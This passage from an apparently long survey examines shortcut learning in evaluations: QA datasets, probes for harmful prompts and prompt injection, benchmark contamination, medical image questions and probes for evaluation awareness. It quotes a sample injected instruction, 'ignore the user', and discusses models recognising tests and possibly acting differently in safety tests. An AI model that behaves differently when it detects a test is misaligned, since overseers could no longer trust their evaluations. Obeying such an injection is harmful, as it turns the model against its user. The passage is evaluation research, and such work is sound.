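The best outside datasets added little to the internal test. Ranking the models by TriviaQA score put only three more pairs in the correct order than ranking them by SQuAD score, which is too few to call TriviaQA a better predictor of shortcut reliance. Much of the agreement between the rankings probably reflects general ability, since weak models tend to do badly on every dataset and to rely on shortcuts. BERT-Base, the oldest design of the ten, scored lowest on SQuAD, TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA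 and relied most on shortcuts. The rankings differed more for the top models, which are the ones a developer would choose between.

T5-Large, for example, ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions. Its average reliance on shortcuts was 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA-Large, the least reliant model. Most of that difference comes from answer length, which is hard for people too. Over the other four shortcuts, the averages are 2.1% and 1.8%, so choosing T5-Large would have been a smaller mistake than it first appears.

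### Outside datasets that teach the same shortcuts

Štefánik and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Large model on each outside dataset to find out whether it contains SQuAD's shortcuts, then used SQuAD questions to measure how much each model relied on them. Models trained on three of the five datasets relied on the shortcuts at least as much as a SQuAD-trained model did. For TriviaQA and SearchQA, the measured reliance was about five times as large as for SQuAD. The models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA still relied significantly on three and four of the seven shortcuts tested, respectively.

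These five-fold differences may exaggerate what models learn from the datasets. SQuAD questions are written in a style unfamiliar to a model trained on TriviaQA, so any difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions may hurt it more. But it is hard to explain why these models fail on the same side of each split unless they learned similar habits from their training data.

Shared shortcuts do not fully explain why some datasets ranked the models badly. Training on TriviaQA taught models the shortcuts strongly, yet scores on it still ranked the models well. Scores on NaturalQuestions ranked them badly, even though training on it taught the shortcuts no more than training on SQuAD did. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the datasets' format is the reason. SearchQA marks the boundaries between parts of its passages and NaturalQuestions contains references within the text, so a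 score on either may mostly measure how well a model handles those features.

Mikula and colleagues give more direct evidence that a model's outside score can rise along with its reliance on a shortcut. They tried to make BERT-Base rely less on shortcuts. One method, confidence regularisation, trains a model to be less certain about examples that a shortcut alone could solve. When they used it against the shortcut based on the distance between question words and answers, the model's score on NaturalQuestions rose by 7.5 points and its average over three outside datasets rose by 2.8, but its reliance on that shortcut also rose, by 1.1 points. Another method reduced reliance the most on average, yet its outside scores fell by an average of 5.3 points. Someone judging by outside scores alone would have concluded that the first method had worked and the second had failed.

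The rise in reliance may not have caused the better score, because training a model to be less certain can help for other reasons. But the experiment shows that a better score on outside data doesn't prove a shortcut is gone.

All of these results concern known shortcuts and older models that are small by current standards. The models could rank differently on shortcuts that nobody has found yet. *Think Twice* also tested two models trained on many tasks. Flan-T5, whose training tasks included SQuAD, came close to the human level of reliance on shortcuts on average. T0, which had not trained on SQuAD, was affected more than the models trained on SQuAD alone.

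### Word counts in safety datasets

Safety datasets may also share a simpler shortcut based on vocabulary. If harmful requests in every dataset mention bombs, poison and hacking, a detector could learn to flag those words in training and do the same on the held-out dataset.

A word-count baseline tests whether such a list would be enough. It predicts the label with a simple formula that uses only which words and short phrases appear in a text. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, ran this baseline because they needed datasets where probes improve gradually as labels are added. They examined 26 public datasets on toxicity, jailbreaks, prompt injection and similar topics. Fourteen had enough suitable data to score once texts from the same conversation or template were kept from appearing in both training and testing. Word counts predicted the labels better than chance in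 all 14, with AUCs from 0.70 to 1.00.

Probes also needed suspiciously few labels to learn these datasets. With 32 labelled examples, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 had a median AUC of 0.90 across the 14 datasets. With as many labels as each dataset allowed, the AUCs ranged from 0.898 to 1.000.

Wu and Wei ran the baseline within one dataset at a time, so a dataset's name could not have helped the baseline. This problem differs from that of the single-class datasets in the 18-dataset study, and balancing the labels would not solve it.

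If a model that only counts words reaches an AUC of 0.95, a probe's score of 0.97 on the same data is weak evidence that the probe recognises intent. The high baseline doesn't prove that the probe counts words, or that counting them is always wrong, since profanity is part of what makes a comment toxic. It also doesn't show that the same words predict harm in other datasets. To test that, researchers have to train the word-counting model on some datasets and test it on another. Sadhu and colleagues did this, and their word-counting model matched the probe.

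In *The Illusion of Intent*, a small gap in performance between datasets appears to be misleading. Probes for malicious intent in agentic systems often perform almost perfectly across datasets, which researchers had taken as a sign that the probes detect intent. When the study removed highly predictive words, the AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had merely lost its signal would score about 0.5. Below 0.10, the probe ranked malicious prompts under harmless ones more than nine times in ten, so the edit must have left or created differences that reversed the ranking. The probes clearly depended on the deleted words, but the size of the drop overstates how much.

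### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Wang and colleagues changed one property of the prompts at a time to find out what probes had learned. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful one, and it was over 98% accurate on new prompts from those datasets. Naive Bayes, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same kind of data.

Leaving datasets out did reveal a problem in this case. Probes trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. A likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while the prompts in the two left-out datasets are mostly commands, as is much of Alpaca. If so, the result depended on which datasets were left out, and a probe trained on AdvBench might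 have done well on HarmBench by recognising the same style.

The researchers next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread." A probe that detects harm should classify these new prompts as harmless. Finally, they had GPT-4o rephrase the new prompts so that they no longer followed the original pattern. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

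| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the cleaned prompts as harmful, and most of these false alarms disappeared after rephrasing. The results in the middle column are good evidence that the probes responded to the form of an instruction. Some replacements read oddly, but the probes should not flag an odd sentence about bread as harmful.

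The recovery after rephrasing is harder to interpret because the probes may classify almost anything unfamiliar as harmless, as the probes in the left-out test did with most of HarmBench. Rephrasing the harmful originals too would help settle this. If the probes then missed the rephrased versions, they would have learned the pattern and little else.

Wang and colleagues tested for trigger words using harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of these questions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found a similar weakness in models trained to resist prompt attacks. Inserting a single trigger token raised false refusals by up to 50%.

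When the researchers asked the three models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of prompts in each of four datasets. That suggests the probes missed information the models had. However, the models would also need to be asked about the cleaned prompts to rule out that they were using the same patterns as the probes.

### What minimal pairs would show

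A minimal pair is two examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. Wu and Wei built six large datasets of these pairs. For general harm, they started from requests in public collections and had Claude, Anthropic's model, write a natural version of each and a harmless twin. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". For jailbreaks, they put both requests inside the same public jailbreak text.

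This design matches harmful and harmless requests almost as closely as possible. Every jailbreak text appears equally often with both, so a probe that detects only the jailbreak text has an AUC of 0.5. A probe that responds only to the form of an instruction also has an AUC of 0.5 if both twins have that form. Trigger words still help a probe unless they are equally common in harmful and harmless requests.

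Balancing the words was difficult. The researchers kept a running count of words that appeared on only one side of a pair and steered later pairs towards using them on the other side. Even so, pairs in which only the harmful request contained "never" outnumbered the reverse by 13,896. Further editing reduced this to 7,377 of about 523,000 pairs. By the site-only formula, the presence of "never" would then give an AUC of only 0.507, but hundreds of small imbalances could add up. The median pair also differs by seven words, so the pairs are minimal only in a loose sense.

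Minimal pairs also narrow the task. In the prompt-injection dataset, both requests in a pair appear inside the same planted instruction, and the label depends on whether the request is harmful. An instruction to ignore the user and explain how to print stage money is labeled harmless, though it would count as an attack in many injection benchmarks. A probe could do well on these pairs and still miss the innocent-looking instructions that Liu found hardest for detectors.

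In Wu and Wei's experiments, probes could learn from such data, but they needed many labels. The main dataset pairs true and false statements of fact. Probes trained on few labels scored near chance, but with a million labels the AUC was about 0.82 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.94 for the largest. So models hold information that a probe can use without the shortcuts, at least about facts.

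These results come from probes trained on the pairs themselves, so they don't show what a probe trained on public datasets has learned. Researchers could find out by training a probe on the public data and testing it on the pairs. If its AUC stays high on left-out public datasets but falls to about 0.5 on the pairs, the left-out datasets probably share a shortcut with the training data.

### Reading a small or large gap

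What a held-out gap permits one to infer depends on whether the suspected shortcut also works in the left-out dataset.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works in the left-out set | The model may have learned the task, the shortcut or both. The score cannot tell these apart. | Something else changed, such as the format, the difficulty, the labels or another shortcut. The model may still rely on this one. |
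| Shortcut fails in the left-out set | The model probably does not rely heavily on this shortcut, unless the left-out examples are easier in some other way. | The model may have lost the shortcut, but other changes could also have caused the drop. Matching or edited examples can help to separate them. |

TriviaQA belongs in the top right. A model trained on it learned the same shortcuts as models trained on SQuAD, yet the SQuAD-trained models averaged 43 points lower on TriviaQA. Without measuring reliance on the shortcuts separately, a researcher might have concluded from that drop that the shortcuts had stopped working.

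Researchers can find which row applies by training a classifier that sees only the suspected shortcut, such as word counts, and testing it on the left-out dataset. If that classifier does well, a small gap for the full model doesn't show that the full model avoids the shortcut. Each suspected shortcut needs its own check, because the same dataset can belong in the top row for vocabulary and the bottom row for format.

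The shortcut may also work for most of a left-out dataset and fail for the rest, and Salaudeen and colleagues found that a pooled score can hide such failures. Splitting the left-out set as Mikula and colleagues split SQuAD would give a separate score for the examples where the shortcut fails. That score is more useful than the overall gap if there are enough of these examples and they are not simply harder in general.

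## General-purpose models scored on suites they were not trained on

The question-answering models and most of the prompt detectors discussed so far learned their task from labelled datasets, whereas a general-purpose language model learns mostly from a huge amount of web text. Developers then score it on a suite of benchmarks, which might include medical exams, maths contests and programming tasks, ideally without having trained it on any of them. They score multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, the same way. Because the whole suite is left out of training, there is no internal score to compare with and therefore no held-out gap to interpret.

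The hospital shortcut cannot arise in its original form when a model is scored on a suite it was not trained on. Every image used to train the pneumonia network came with a label, so the network could learn that Mount Sinai's X-rays were more often positive. A model that has never received a benchmark's questions with their answers may still recognise the benchmark, but it has not learned which answers are common there. If the correct option is equally often A, B, C, D or E, recognising the benchmark alone gives the model a 20% chance of being right, the same as guessing.

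A model can again learn a link between source and answer if its training data included the benchmark or something closely related to it. A score can also mislead if the questions contain clues that let the model answer without the intended skill, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Training on the test questions or their siblings

Many benchmarks come with a public training set that the same people built in the same way. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can learn from such a set without seeing the images. They used ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from four American health systems. They trained a small text-only model, which predated the benchmark by about nine months, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, this model outscored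 all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This is close to the hospital shortcut, because the model learned patterns from one source's labelled examples, and those patterns also held in the test. The result does not show how much commercial models have gained from sibling datasets, since the researchers deliberately trained this model on such data.

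Gains from training on some benchmarks may not extend to others. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) applied a form of leave-one-dataset-out evaluation to HELM Lite, a popular benchmark suite. It trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on nine parts of the suite and tested it on the one left out. The paper concludes that training on selected benchmarks can produce strong leaderboard scores without meaningful generalisation.

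Test questions also end up in training data, because most benchmarks are public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, overlapped with one large web corpus. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites an OpenAI test of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Every frontier model tested could reproduce the correct fix or exact details for some of the problems. Neither finding shows how much this affected scores.

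Measuring the effect requires new questions of the same kind, which maths contests supply every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American qualifying exam. Many models scored 10–20% higher on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would predict. The organisers and format were the same in both years, so leaked problems are the most likely explanation. However, each edition has only 30 problems, so one year's problems may suit the models better by chance.

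In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how coding models performed on SWE-bench Verified and on a disguised version of it. They renamed files and functions consistently, reordered the code, rewrote the lines near the bug and reworded the task, without changing what the program did. They repeated the comparison on 110 similar tasks that postdate GPT-5.4-mini's release.

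| Model and tasks | Solved, original | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the clearest leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Gemini's drop of 14.4 points is the largest, but it comes from tasks selected for leakage. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the task lowered them by at most 2.0. Prior exposure to these programs therefore seems to have raised scores more than memorized task wording did. That exposure makes the models more useful to someone who works on the same open-source programs, but not to a company with private code.

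The unchanged score on the newer tasks suggests that the disguise itself does not make problems harder. But GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of those 110 tasks. On the older tasks, it solved about a quarter fewer when they were disguised. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, which random variation could have masked.

Inflated scores matter less for comparing models if all the models gain equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 older open models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly generated questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

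The method can detect leakage. Models deliberately trained on the test questions were about 19 points more accurate on the originals than on the paraphrases, after allowing for differences in difficulty. Two models trained only on a benchmark's official training set showed no such advantage.

That last result does not show that sibling data are harmless. A model that learns from sibling data what a benchmark's correct options tend to look like will score higher on both the originals and the paraphrases. The difference between the two scores will stay near zero, so the text-only X-ray model could pass this test.

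Rankings can change much more when the answers were available to some models during training but not to others. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) asked models to forecast events, some of which had happened before a model's training data ended. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those. When the study kept only the 94 of 208 questions without this problem, the new ranking correlated with the old one at just 0.532, though using fewer questions would change the ranking somewhat anyway.

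Some benchmark makers keep part of their test private to detect leakage. In *GIM* (2026), ability estimates from the public and private parts correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public part than on the private part. The paper does not treat this as proof of memorisation, since the two parts may differ in other ways. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends setting aside a random sample of questions when a benchmark is built. Any later score gap beyond chance would then be hard to attribute to a difference between the two sets of questions.

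### Answering medical questions without the image

A question can contain clues to its answer even if the model has never trained on the benchmark. Researchers can test for this by removing the question's image, much as others covered the lungs in X-rays. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 743 multiple-choice questions from the medical journal NEJM and 1,141 from JAMA, each combining a short case description with one or more images. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image, on which guessing would score 20%.

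| Model | NEJM, with / without image | JAMA, with / without image | Image required, with / without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

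On the ordinary questions, a case description can legitimately point to the diagnosis, so high accuracy without the image is not necessarily a flaw. It is harder to justify on the 175 questions that require the image, where four of the five models did much better than guessing. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer.

To find the clue, the researchers replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the guessing rate, so it must have been using the original set of options. The experiment can't show how it used them. GPT-5 may have ruled out the less plausible diagnoses, or the options may have helped it recall a question from its training data, since the question itself was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

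The images also affected the answers. For 40 questions, the researchers substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, still well above guessing, so it often gave the answer that matched the new image. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read, which could explain part of the drop.

Asadi and colleagues found similar results with models from late 2025. They tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. That ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that normally scored 50% on four-option questions would keep half its accuracy by guessing at random.

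The researchers also cleaned three of the benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images. Independent random guessing by three models would have removed 49% (1 − 0.8³), so the method discards many sound questions. It also keeps the questions these models find hard. Even with the images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing.

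Swapping the image is a better test than removing it, because the model still receives a normal input. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. They then repeated the question with X-rays from other patients, one for which the correct answer was the same and one for which it was the opposite. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would always keep its answer after the first swap and always change it after the second. For each model, the table covers the questions it answered correctly with the original X-ray.

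| Model | Kept its answer when it was still correct | Changed its answer when it had become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answer about equally often after either swap, so its changes depended little on the finding. The other three used the X-ray, but about half the time they repeated an answer that the new X-ray had made wrong. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

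How well models perform without images depends on the benchmark. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that removing the image reduced nearly every model's performance less than removing the question did. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy without the image was close to chance. *JMed48k* (2026) compared 20 models' answers to Japanese licensing-exam questions with and without the images. For the proprietary models, adding the images fixed many wrong answers and introduced few new errors.

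### Recognising a test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that the best models reached an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

Other researchers look for this ability inside a model by training a linear probe on its activations. Such a probe may detect only the format, since benchmarks are full of multiple-choice questions and ordinary chats are not. Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from the opening messages of real chats. She then tested it on chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions and on the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark. She also trained a second probe on examples of all four kinds.

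| Input | Standard probe: classified as a test | Second probe: classified as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100% |

The standard probe clearly followed the format. Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned to recognise the context does not follow, because each of the four datasets carries only one label. A probe could get these scores by recognising the datasets, as a network could with the COVID-19 image sets. The 100% in the bottom row is particularly suspicious, because the first line of a conversation contains little to suggest a test. Testing the second probe on datasets left out of its training would help settle this.

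Some evidence suggests that format is not the whole explanation. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a probe identified tests with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. Length and special characters are therefore unlikely to explain the probe's result, but these controls do not cover other cues, such as a multiple-choice layout.

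Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models why they thought a prompt was or was not a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons were about formatting or artificial-looking details. In models with around 12 billion, about 60% were, and most of the rest involved remembering a benchmark or reasoning about the prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its judgement, and all six models are far smaller than the leading ones.

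A model can recognise a test without changing its answers. For example, knowing that a maths problem comes from a test does not help to solve it. Recognition matters more in a safety test, where a model might refuse a harmful request that it would carry out in ordinary use. As with hospital signatures, only an intervention can show that the cue changes the answer. The studies above measure only whether a model or a probe can identify a test. Singh and Chaudhary intervened by editing prompts and adjusting activations, which reversed about 70% of the models' judgements that a prompt was a test, but they did not measure whether the models then performed the tasks differently.

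Asadi and colleagues came closest to testing whether a question's source affects the model's answer. With the images missing, adding a sentence that named the benchmark raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions. They suspect the model had learned the benchmarks' patterns from public or leaked data. But the name "MicroVQA" also suggests that the missing image came from a microscope, which could help by itself. Naming a different microscopy benchmark would have separated these explanations.

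No one seems to have published a direct test of source confounding in general-purpose models. Such a test would present the same questions and images with the name and layout of the benchmark they came from, with those of another benchmark, and with neither. If the model's answers shifted towards those common in the benchmark the questions appeared to come from, the model would be using source identity much as a hospital classifier does.

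### What a suite average hides

A suite average combines scores from datasets that can test quite different skills. Clinicians working with Gu and colleagues rated the NEJM questions as demanding in both reasoning and image reading, but judged that most JAMA questions could be solved from the text. When the researchers removed the images, GPT-4o lost 29.6 points on NEJM and 1.0 on JAMA, so the average loss of 15.3 points is far from the result on either dataset. The two sets also differ in their patients, images and question writers. We can't tell from the scores alone which difference matters, and the same is true when a model is tested at a new hospital.

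The average also depends on how many questions come from each dataset. Lotfinia and colleagues included MedGemma-27B-text, a model that received no X-rays and answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions from a source where the finding was always present and 46.4% on 1,400 questions from a more balanced source, for an overall score of 57.5%. Doubling the number of questions from the first source would have raised the overall score to 64.2% with no change to the model. The model could score well on the first source without recognising it, because it usually answered "yes" and "yes" was always correct there. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, was 49.4%, no better than guessing.

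The mix of questions can also change which model ranks first. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) built sets of yes-or-no questions about images in which only the share of questions with a misleading cue changed. Each model's expected error then changes linearly with that share, so the ranking of two models can reverse at most once. Suppose model A gets 60% of the misleading questions wrong and 10% of the others, while model B gets 30% and 20% wrong. A has the lower error when fewer than a quarter of the questions are misleading, and B has the lower error when more than a quarter are. When half are misleading, for example, A's error is 35% and B's is 25%. If a suite does not report this share, its ranking may reverse on another set of questions.

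A few studies have changed only the protocol. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tested models on questions about a marked spot in an image, varying the marker's size, shape, colour and label while keeping the images and questions the same. Accuracy changed by up to 21%, and the ranking of leading models often reversed.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used different question formats on the same source material, maths and physics papers from before and after each model's training data ended. When a language model turned the physics papers into multi-step problems, all eight models scored 0.4 to 5.9 points higher on the newer papers. When the researchers instead removed words from the abstracts for models to fill in, three of the models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the newer papers. The differences are small, but they suggest that a steady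 score on new material does not rule out leakage, because the question format may fail to reveal it. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on newer items, but for GPT-5.4 there were only three newer items.

There is less evidence on the effect of population. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their image swaps on 1,380 questions about X-rays from Stanford, and every model behaved broadly as before. This supports their findings, but the patients, scanners and labels all changed together. Nobody seems to have tested a general-purpose model while varying only the population.
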